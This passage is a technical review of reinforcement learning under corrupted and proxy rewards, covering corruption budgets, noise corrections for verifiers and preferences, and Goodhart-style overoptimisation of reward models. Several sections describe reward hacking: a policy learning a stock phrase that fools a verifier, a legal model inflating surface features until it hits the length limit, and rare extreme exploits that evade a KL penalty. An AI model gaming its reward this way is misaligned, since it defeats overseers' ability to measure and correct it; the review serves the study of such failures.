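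Algorithms such as EXP3 make up for rarely choosing an arm by dividing its observed reward by the probability of choosing it. An adversary can exploit this by waiting until the learner chooses an unlikely arm and then altering the reward. If the probability of choosing that arm was 0.001, a false reward of 1 counts as 1,000.

*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) cites a 2024 result that combines the two problems differently. The rewards change arbitrarily and are treated as the true rewards, while a budget limits only the changes to the transitions. The regret is again of order √T + C.

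No learner can beat the lower bound of order C in clean rewards, so a smaller bound can hold only for regret in the altered rewards. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a regret of order U + √(UC), where U grows only as (log T)² for a given task. For large C this is much less than C. Wei and colleagues say that an earlier bound of this form also uses a different definition of regret.

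### A million episodes

The table compares four bounds for T = 1,000,000 when an episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the task. Regret cannot exceed 1,000,000, so a bound above that is uninformative. The papers also define C somewhat differently, so the rows show how the bounds grow but not how much regret each algorithm would have.

| Bound | Source | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
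| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1 + C)√T + C² | Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues | 11,100 | 111,000 | nothing | nothing |
| √T + C² | Chen and colleagues, stronger adversary | 1,100 | 11,000 | nothing | nothing |
| √((1 + C)T) | Wei and colleagues, many states | 3,300 | 10,000 | 31,600 | 100,000 |
| √T + C | Wei and colleagues, few states | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

In the last row, the regret bound is 1,000 even without an adversary. A budget of 1,000 only doubles it, so the order of the regret doesn't change. With a budget of 10,000, corruption accounts for 10,000 of the bound's 11,000. That budget gives the adversary complete control over 1% of the episodes, but the average loss is still only 0.011 per episode.

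### Errors that never stop

Temporary faults, such as a sensor that gives wrong readings until someone repairs it, fit the budget model well. If the sensor fails for one day in a thousand, C is at most T/1,000, which is 1,000 over a million rounds.

A proxy reward that is wrong by a fixed amount e whenever the agent takes a certain action uses up a budget of C = eT over T rounds, because C counts the largest possible change in every round. With e = 0.05 and a million rounds, C is 50,000 and the bound √T + C is 51,000, or 0.051 per round. With 100 million rounds, the bound is still 0.0501 per round. More data therefore no longer guarantees a policy closer to the best one, and the bound is hardly more useful than the general bound for a biased reward.

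For the robot that blows dust out of its own bin, the bound on the loss is about 0.9 a minute. The robot loses 0.6 a minute if it blows dust for the entire run, so the guarantee would hold even if the robot failed completely.

Intermittent errors can add regret in proportion to the number of rounds, T, if they never become rarer. Gupta and colleagues consider an adversary that corrupts each round with a fixed probability η. Their regret bound contains a term ηT because the adversary can shift every arm's average reward by up to η throughout the run.

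The learner may not detect that the budget has grown so large. Wei and colleagues' method detects an underestimated budget only when one copy collects less observed reward than a more cautious copy. If every copy learns to blow dust, they all collect 0.9 a minute, so comparing them doesn't reveal the underestimate.

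## 2018 to 2026: correcting rewards and preferences that are flipped at random

If a designer knows an annotator's error rates, and those rates depend only on the true label, a subtraction and a division remove the bias from the annotator's random mistakes. Unlike a corruption budget, this correction suits an annotator who keeps making such mistakes. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon, Ravikumar and Tewari, 2013) presented it for programs that learn from labelled examples, and researchers have since applied it to rewards, human preferences and the training of language models.

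### The corrected reward

For the careless annotator, the average observed reward was f₊ + J × true reward, where J is one minus the false-positive rate f₊ and the false-negative rate f₋. Solving for the true reward gives

corrected reward = (observed reward − f₊) / J.

Suppose the cleaning robot's annotator passes 10% of dirty patches and fails 30% of clean ones. J is then 0.6, so a mark of 1 becomes 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 and a mark of 0 becomes −0.1 / 0.6 = −1/6. The averages come out right for both kinds of patch:

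- clean patch: 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × (−1/6) = 1.05 − 0.05 = 1
- dirty patch: 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (−1/6) = 0.15 − 0.15 = 0

Each corrected reward is wrong on its own, since neither 1.5 nor −1/6 is a possible true reward. The method therefore relies entirely on averaging, which takes more samples when J is small because dividing a number by J multiplies its variance by 1/J². If half the patches are clean, exact marks have a variance of 0.25 and corrected marks have a variance of 0.67, so the robot needs about 2.7 times as many photographs as it would with exact marks to reach the same precision. With error rates of 0.4 and 0.5, J is 0.1, the variance is about 25, and the robot needs 99 times as many.

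The extra photographs are needed because the annotator makes mistakes. The correction multiplies the difference between two rooms' averages and the random error by the same factor, so it doesn't make the better room easier to find. A robot that compares the uncorrected averages needs just as many photographs.

### When the correction changes the best policy

If rewards are binary, episodes have a fixed length and the same two error rates apply everywhere, the best policy stays the same as long as J is positive, so the robot can skip the correction. The correction matters in several cases, including when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts.

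The robot may have to weigh marks against something it measures exactly, such as power use. Suppose cleaning the kitchen uses 0.2 a minute more power than cleaning the hall, in the same units as the reward. The kitchen's true lead of 0.3 is more than enough to justify the extra power. In uncorrected marks the lead is only 0.18, so the robot will choose the hall.

Different annotators may also judge different rooms. If a strict annotator fails half of the clean patches in the kitchen and passes no dirty ones, the kitchen's average mark is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If a lenient annotator passes 30% of the dirty patches in the hall and fails no clean ones, the hall's average is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. Correcting each average with its own annotator's error rates recovers 0.6 for the kitchen and 0.3 for the hall.

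Rewards with more than two levels can mislead the agent even if the same rates apply everywhere. Wang and colleagues describe the errors with a *confusion matrix* C, whose rows give the probability of each observed level for each true level. Suppose a dust sensor reports 0, 0.5 or 1, but a heavy load blocks it 60% of the time:

| True reward | Sensor reads 0 | Sensor reads 0.5 | Sensor reads 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
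| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

An action that always removes a heavy load averages 0.4, less than one that always removes a medium load. The corrected rewards have to average to the true reward in every row, which means

C × (corrected rewards) = (true rewards), or corrected rewards = C⁻¹ × (true rewards).

Here they are 0, 0.5 and 2.5, and the heavy load's average is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, as it should be. The method requires C to have an inverse. With two levels, the determinant of C is J, so J must not be zero.

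If the flips are random given the true reward, the corrected reward meets the noise conditions of the Q-learning proofs. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning then converges to the correct values for the true reward. For a version that draws its samples from a simulator, their bound on the number of samples is 1/det(C)² times the bound for exact rewards, which is 2.8 times for a J of 0.6.

This factor can be far too large when rewards have many levels. Suppose a sensor has 17 levels and replaces one reading in ten with a different level chosen at random. The determinant is 0.17, so the factor is 36, but the correction stretches the rewards by only 12%.

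Wang and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, in which an agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, for up to 200 steps. The noise turned some of these rewards into −1. If it flips more than half of them, the average reward per step is negative, and the best policy for the observed reward is to let the pole fall immediately. With the heaviest noise in their main comparison, Q-learning scored 57 when trained on the observed rewards, 178 when trained on rewards corrected with known error rates, and 172 when the error rates were estimated. Averaging the observed rewards without correcting them generally did not produce the best policy.

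In five Atari games with a moderate noise level, correction with estimated noise rates raised the total score by 81%. About 70% of that gain came from *Carnival*, and the score in *Seaquest* fell from 409 to 262.

### Preferences with extra flips

People who compare two responses often disagree, and some of this disagreement is useful. The usual model of such choices, which Lang and colleagues also start from, is the *Bradley–Terry model*. With its parameter β set to 1, the probability P that a person prefers response 1 is 73% if its reward is 1 higher than that of response 2, and 95% if it is 3 higher. In the first case, the 27% of votes for response 2 indicate how small the difference in reward is, so a program that infers rewards from choices should not treat them as errors.

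Now suppose that people also click the wrong button with probability ε, whatever they are comparing. The share of recorded votes for response 1 becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)P,

which is the formula for flipped rewards with both error rates equal to ε and J = 1 − 2ε. The same subtraction and division recover P.

Without the correction, the program underestimates large gaps more than small ones, because it calculates rewards from the logarithm of the odds. With ε = 0.2, it estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.57 and a true gap of 3 as 1.22, and its estimate never exceeds 1.39, however large the true gap is. This can change which policy appears best. Suppose people compare every response with a refusal worth 0. A safe answer is worth 1, and an ambitious one is worth 3 the 40% of the time it succeeds and 0 otherwise. The ambitious answer is worth more on average, at 1.2, but its average inferred reward is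 only 0.49, less than the safe answer's 0.57.

The designer also has to separate wrong clicks from ordinary disagreement. If 64% of people prefer one response, the reward gap between the two may be 0.57 with no wrong clicks, or 1 with a fifth of all clicks wrong. Comparisons in which one response is obviously better can distinguish these cases, since almost all the disagreement on them must come from wrong clicks.

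Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied the correction in 2024 to *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a language model on pairs of responses without first inferring a reward function. For each pair, the method calculates a loss that falls as the model favours the preferred response more strongly. Let ℓ be the loss for the order on record and ℓ′ the loss for the opposite order. The robust version uses

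[(1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′] / (1 − 2ε),

which for ε = 0.2 is 1.33ℓ − 0.33ℓ′. In the average over the flips, the loss for the correct order has weight 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and the loss for the wrong order has weight 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.

The minus sign leaves the corrected loss with no lower limit. The ordinary loss is log(1 + e^−h), where h measures how strongly the model favours the recorded response, and it cannot fall below zero. The corrected loss approaches −0.33h for large h. If every pair has only one vote, a flexible model can keep lowering the loss by exaggerating each recorded preference, including the flipped ones. Averaging helps only if similar pairs recur often enough, or if the model is too simple to fit each pair separately.

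### Corrected gradients for language models

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program or another model, called the *verifier*, marks each of a language model's responses right (1) or wrong (0). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections for the verifier's errors. The *backward correction* replaces each mark with the corrected reward and needs both the false-positive and false-negative rates. The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate, f₋. It multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by f₋ if the mark is 1 and by f₋ − 1 if the mark is 0.

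With error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, these weights are 0.3 and −0.7. A right response gets an average weight of 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and a wrong one gets 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6. On average, training has no direct effect on right responses and makes wrong ones less likely. This raises the probability of right ones, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

The forward weight is the mark minus 0.7. Subtracting a constant baseline does not change the expected gradient of REINFORCE, so the uncorrected marks give the same expected gradient as the forward weights. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. The table shows this equality for the robot that picks one room at random, cleans for a minute and stops, with the annotator from the start of this section.

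| Marks | Weight after 1 | Weight after 0 | Mean gradient | Variance / (mean gradient)² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| exact | 1 | 0 | 0.075 | 19 |
| noisy, uncorrected | 1 | 0 | 0.045 | 45 |
| noisy, forward | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.045 | 41 |
| noisy, backward | 1.5 | −1/6 | 0.075 | 37 |

All four gradients point towards the kitchen. The last column is proportional to the number of rollouts the robot needs for a given relative precision, and the corrections reduce it only slightly. Cai and colleagues recommend the forward correction because the backward correction divides by J, which increases the variance. The division also increases the gradient, and in this example the backward correction has slightly less noise relative to its gradient. But the backward correction depends more on good estimates of the error rates. When Cai and colleagues overestimated them, J was too small and the backward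 correction performed worse, while the forward correction's performance hardly changed.

The length of the gradient matters when training also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually β times the KL divergence. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of a right response by e^(1/β) with exact marks and by e^(J/β) with noisy ones. If the reference model is right 20% of the time and β is 0.5, this policy is right 65% of the time with exact marks and 45% with a J of 0.6. The correction restores the 65%, as would multiplying β by 0.6. Cai and colleagues set β to 0.001, which makes both percentages practically 100.

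### Why standardising the rewards cancels the correction

Most of this research uses *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question and standardises each reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This undoes any correction that subtracts one constant and divides by another. For example, rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 standardise to 1, 1, −1 and −1. The corrected rewards of 1.5, 1.5, −1/6 and −1/6 have a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 5/6, so they standardise to the same values.

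Cai and colleagues therefore do not divide by the group's standard deviation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) offers two alternatives. One is a variant called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation. The correction then only multiplies the reward part of the update by 1/J, because f₊ cancels when the average is subtracted.

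The other alternative is to divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that exact marks would have had. The flips add a known amount to the variance of the corrected rewards:

[p f₋(1 − f₋) + (1 − p) f₊(1 − f₊)] / J²,

where p is the average corrected reward, an estimate of the share of right responses. With p = 0.5 and the earlier error rates, this is 0.15 / 0.36 = 0.42. Subtracting it from the total of 0.67 leaves 0.25, which is the variance of exact marks. In a small group the estimate can come out negative, so El Mansouri and colleagues replace values that are too low with a small positive number.

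### Where the error rates come from

Wang and colleagues estimate the confusion matrix while the agent learns. For each state and action, they take the most frequent observed reward as the true one and count how often other values occur. This method needs deterministic true rewards, and it fails if an error is more common than the correct value. For example, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.6, J is still 0.3, so the correction itself would work. But most observed rewards for a right action are 0, so the majority vote treats the action as wrong.

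El Mansouri and colleagues measure the verifier's error rates on questions with known answers. They set aside 20% of the training questions, corrupt half of the correct answers by changing numbers or inserting bugs, and count the verifier's mistakes. One model that grades mathematics accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones. A model that grades code accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23% of right ones, which gives a J of only 0.24.

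To estimate J to within a relative error d with a failure probability of at most q, it is enough to have

2 log(4/q) / (d²J²)

examples of each kind. For a J of 0.6, an error of 10% and 95% confidence, that is about 2,400 right and 2,400 wrong answers. El Mansouri and colleagues had 747 of each, which guarantees errors of at most 18% and 24% for their two mathematics verifiers. The guarantee covers only answers like those in the sample. A language model's own wrong answers may be more plausible than a correct answer with a changed number, and the verifier may accept them more often.

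Cai and colleagues instead estimate the false-negative rate from responses generated during training. Their main verifier is a rule-based program that rarely accepts a wrong answer but sometimes rejects a right one because of its format. A small language model rechecks a random 10% of the rejected responses. Suppose the program accepts 424 responses and rejects 600, and the language model overturns 12 of the 60 rejections it checks. That implies about 120 false negatives among all 600 rejections, so the estimated false-negative rate is 120 / (120 + 424) = 22%. The estimate can follow changes in the policy, but it depends on the language model's judgments and assumes that the program accepts no wrong answers.

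### Measured gains

Cai and colleagues trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on six mathematics benchmarks, with one attempt per question.

| Rewards during training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
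| rule-based program | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| program plus second opinions | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| the same plus forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain program. When the models had eight attempts per question, the correction scored slightly lower than the plain program for two of the four models. Second opinions were meant to repair wrong rejections, but used alone they lowered the one-attempt score for three of the models.

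Gains were larger in a test with artificial errors. The verifier wrongly rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 17.6% after uncorrected training, below its score before training, and about 31% and 32% with the two corrections. J was at least 0.35 for every format, so in theory, the errors should have slowed learning but not lowered the score. The corrected versions also omitted the usual standardisation, which may account for part of the difference.

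El Mansouri and colleagues trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and their full correction raised accuracy in all 25 comparisons in their main results. With real verifiers, accuracy rose by 2.3 to 6.7 points on grade-school mathematics and by 0.1 and 1.5 points on programming.

The size of these gains is uncertain. El Mansouri and colleagues also tested a version that corrects the rewards and then divides by their ordinary standard deviation. They show that this produces the same updates as no correction, so its accuracy should have matched that of uncorrected training. Instead, it was 3.7 points lower with one verifier and 0.8 points higher with the other. The researchers take the lower result as evidence that the variance adjustment is needed. But if the two versions really were equivalent, the 3.7-point difference came from variation between runs, and many of the reported gains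 are smaller than that. Still, all 25 comparisons showed a gain, which chance alone is unlikely to produce.

Removing bias cannot explain all of the results. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% after correction, compared with 65.7% when it trained on exact marks, yet a correction cannot supply information that exact marks lack. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a form of regularisation. Wang and colleagues also saw correction outperform exact rewards in some of their games and guessed that the added noise helped the agent explore.

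### Errors that one rate does not describe

All these methods assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true label. Cai and colleagues note that some language models used as verifiers are more likely to accept a wrong answer that begins with a stock phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers begin this way, and the verifier accepts 60% of them, accepts no other wrong answers, and rejects 10% of right ones. The overall false-positive rate is 0.3 and J is 0.6. After the correction, wrong answers with the phrase receive an average reward of (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.5, and those without it receive −0.5. The policy therefore learns to use the phrase on questions it cannot solve. Cai and colleagues express the remaining bias as a covariance between the verifier's mistakes and the features of the response. Gupta and Joshi report that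 nobody has tested either correction against a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger.

Preferences can have the same problem. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) describes a person comparing two robot clips in which a football is barely visible. The clips look alike, so the person may choose wrongly even if the robot did much better in one of them. The Bradley–Terry model allows for frequent wrong choices only when the two clips' rewards are close.

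Li and colleagues simulated such errors in walking and running tasks, flipping 10% to 40% of the preferences. In one version, they reversed every preference between clips whose predicted returns were close. The flip rate for those pairs is 100%, so collecting more votes only adds support for the wrong order. Correcting every pair with the overall flip rate does not help either. Suppose the true preference for a clip is 60%, which reversal turns into 40%. If the overall rate is 20%, the correction gives (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 33%, which is even further from 60%.

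RIME, a method that filters out suspicious preferences, was designed for uniform flips. When errors depended on features instead, its performance dropped sharply in some settings, and methods without any filter did better in most. RIME does not use the unbiased correction, so these results are only indirect evidence about that correction. Errors that depend on features are not always worse than uniform ones. In one walking task, RIME performed better with flips that depended on how forcefully the robot moved its joints than with the same number of uniform flips.

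Wrong answer keys cause a more direct failure. Suppose a question's key is wrong and matches 60% of the model's wrong responses. The verifier rejects every right response and accepts 60% of the wrong ones, so J for this question is 1 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.6. If half the questions have such keys and the rest have correct ones, the average J is 0.2. Dividing by 0.2 makes every update five times as large, including those that point in the wrong direction.

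*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tests this case with wrong answer keys taken from a language model's own mistakes. When half the keys were wrong, the forward correction did about as well as ordinary GRPO, and both scored more than 3 points below GRPO with correct keys on a standard mathematics benchmark. According to Gupta and Joshi, the correction failed even when given the true error rates.

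A full confusion matrix between answers could in principle record which wrong answer replaces which right one. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) argues that this does not suit RLVR, because the wrong labels have no fixed set of classes. The answer to a mathematics problem can be any number or formula, so the matrix would have unlimited rows, and most questions occur only once in the data. Reducing every answer to right or wrong makes the matrix small enough to estimate, but discards the information about which wrong answer earns the reward.

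## 2016 to 2026: optimising a reward that only approximates the goal

When designers can't measure the true reward, they use a *proxy reward*, which is based on something easier to measure than the goal, such as the points in the boat race that Clark and Amodei wrote about in 2016. A confusion matrix, which can describe an annotator who makes a few kinds of mistake at fixed rates, can't describe such a reward. For language models, the proxy is often a *reward model*, a neural network that has learned from people's comparisons to score responses.

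A reward model's error on a given response is usually fixed. These errors may cancel out across all responses, but training favours responses with high scores, which the model tends to overrate. The usual summary is *Goodhart's law*, named after Charles Goodhart for his work on monetary policy: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### What a high score selects

Write the score of each response as

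proxy reward = true reward + error.

Suppose a response's score is the sum of its true reward and an error, which vary independently from response to response, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A response that scores 3 then has an expected true reward of 1.5, because the true reward and the error contribute equally to a high score on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule that the expected true reward is the score multiplied by the true reward's share of the total variance, as in Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse. Selecting responses with higher scores always raises the expected true reward, but by less than the increase in score. The top 0.1% of responses by score have an average true reward of 2.4, compared with 3.4 for the top 0.1% by true reward.

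Now suppose the error is 1,000 for one response in a thousand and 0 for all others. The top 1% by proxy still have an average true reward of 2.4, because nine-tenths of them have a high true reward. The top 0.1% are the responses with the error of 1,000, and their average true reward is 0. Subtracting 1 from every score would give the error a mean of zero but wouldn't change the ranking.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

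Training usually limits selection with a penalty of β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The hope is that a policy close to the reference will stay where the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail if the error is *heavy-tailed*, which means that

e^(tx) × P(error > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0.

Extreme errors are then more common than under any exponential distribution.

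The proof builds a policy that behaves like the reference policy almost all the time but produces a response with an extreme score slightly more often. If it produces scores above x with probability c/x, these responses alone contribute at least c to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/x) × log(1 / P(score > x)).

With heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than x, so the divergence shrinks to zero as x increases, but the contribution to the reward does not.

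For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, and c is 10. The true reward is much less spread out, so the error determines the extreme scores.

| Errors above | Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the new policy | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |

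If the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a policy would need a KL divergence of about 5,000 to produce errors above 1,000 with probability 1%. A KL divergence of K can raise the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by at most σ√(2K). The same limit applies to the true reward, so if the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the policy in the second row can improve it by at most 0.07.

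Kwa and colleagues extend the construction to language models, where each new word fragment lengthens the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. For any target for the measured reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If the true reward has light tails, its improvement shrinks to zero as the KL limit does. This result does not require the error and the true reward to be independent.

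The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under a fixed penalty, the proxy reward and the KL divergence will both grow, and the true reward may grow too. They worry more about training that adjusts the penalty to hold the divergence at a target. Once the proxy reward is very large, a policy can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and keep the divergence down by giving up quality elsewhere.

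They also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts from a chat model but were ambiguous on random strings. They then ran a search designed to find adversarial inputs. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but gain only about 0.02 in average reward. This suggests light-tailed errors, although the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

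A bounded reward rules out this failure, since no response can then have an unlimited score. However, Kwa and colleagues point out that the true reward may itself have heavy tails. For example, if a trading program is trained on clipped profits and losses, its reward penalises a ruinous loss no more than a loss at the clipping limit.

### When the error depends on the true reward

With light-tailed errors, independence is enough to make optimisation work. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to

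e^(proxy/β) = e^(true/β) × e^(error/β).

If the error is independent of the true reward, the last factor doesn't affect the distribution of the true reward. The policy therefore gets as much true reward as it would with an exact reward and the same β. In the normal example with β = 0.5, the true reward rises by 2 in both cases, but the KL divergence is 4 with the noisy reward and 2 with the exact one, because the noisy reward also makes the policy select for error.

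If the true reward has no upper bound, its expected value grows without limit as β goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues state this theorem for all light-tailed distributions. The last step of their printed proof assumes the conclusion, but the factorisation above proves the result when both tails are thinner than exponential.

Even if the error has mean zero at every level of true reward, selecting for higher scores may not keep raising the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. For mediocre responses, with true rewards between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. For all other responses, the error is zero. Almost every response that scores above 5 is then a mediocre one with a large positive error, and the average true reward of these responses is only about 0.36. Kwa and colleagues say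 this average approaches 0 as the score threshold rises, but it actually approaches 1, because a response with a true reward near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold than one near 0. With either limit, the average true reward stays bounded however strict the selection.

Real errors probably do depend on quality. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where longer ones are always better. The model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, even when they are already so long that extra length adds nothing. Selecting the highest-scoring answers then favours needlessly long ones.

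### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how far one can optimise against a reward model before quality falls. Collecting human judgements throughout the experiment would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

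They optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the rise in gold reward followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

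The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). If a were 0.8 and b were 0.15, the gain would peak at 1.07 with about 3,300 samples. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gain of b × d.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

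Normally distributed error that is independent of quality can't explain these curves, because the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues also think the error depended on quality, but they can't rule out heavy tails in the reward models Gao and colleagues used.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods such as direct preference optimisation. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, the reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so neither is clearly the better fit.

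Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

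where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K comes from the earlier limit for normal distributions. The other term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. On average at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt, and the best of N independent normal rewards is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean.

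With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the ceiling is 4.2 standard deviations, and increasing the KL divergence beyond 8.7 can't raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling only to 4.7. Random disagreement between annotators doesn't change the ceiling, but more comparisons may be needed to get close to it.

In this model, the ideal proxy is the average true reward given the comparisons. A policy's expected proxy reward then equals its expected true reward, so further optimisation may stop helping but does no harm on average. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured therefore requires a proxy that rates some responses higher than its data justify.

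Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, varying M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies. The pattern persisted when a third of the labels were reversed at random, although the fit was slightly looser. The researchers located each peak by measuring the gold reward, which a designer usually can't do.

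True reward doesn't always rise before it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a training run in which a legal reasoning model received a proxy reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored responses, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, and the two were almost uncorrelated. The model pushed these features so far that its answers hit the length limit.

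### Why the true reward can turn down

A policy's value is linear in its *occupancy*, the discounted share of time it spends taking each action in each state. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this to explain the fall in true reward geometrically. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of occupancies. If the angle between the true and proxy directions is less than 90°, the steepest step towards higher proxy reward also raises the true reward. Once the policy reaches the boundary of the possible occupancies, it has to move along that boundary, and raising the proxy reward can then lower the true reward.

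Suppose the cleaning robot can spend its day cleaning the kitchen, polishing taps or standing idle. A full day in the kitchen has a true reward of 1 and a full day on the taps 0.2, but the proxy reward is 1 for the kitchen and 1.1 for the taps. As vectors, the true and proxy rewards point in directions 36° apart. An idle robot trained on the proxy first increases both activities, until it spends 48% of its time in the kitchen and 52% on the taps, with a true reward of 0.58. After that, it can increase the proxy reward only by moving time from the kitchen to the taps. By the time it spends the whole day on the taps, the proxy reward has risen from 1.05 to 1.10 and the true reward has dropped to 0.20.

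Karwowski and colleagues looked for such drops in small simulated tasks. They randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards, varying the distance between the two. The true reward fell at some point in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, though that figure depends on how they generated the rewards. Skalse and colleagues report that an earlier study by Pan and colleagues used hand-made proxies, and that five of its nine settings led to poor true performance.

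### Proxies that no policy can exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any proxy is safe under every possible course of training. They call a proxy *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. When policies may choose actions at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and those that give every policy the same value. (A constant true reward is the other trivial exception.)

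This again follows from linearity. If the two rewards point in different directions, some small change to the policy increases one and decreases the other. A policy that takes every action with some probability can be changed slightly in any direction. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because these sets also leave room for such changes.

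Any finite set of policies allows useful unhackable proxies if at least two of the policies behave differently. In an example from the paper, a robot can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable because ignoring the kitchen never reverses a preference, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms together.

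Even the better proxy is hackable when policies can make random choices. Always cleaning the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1, while cleaning the attic half the time has a value of 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

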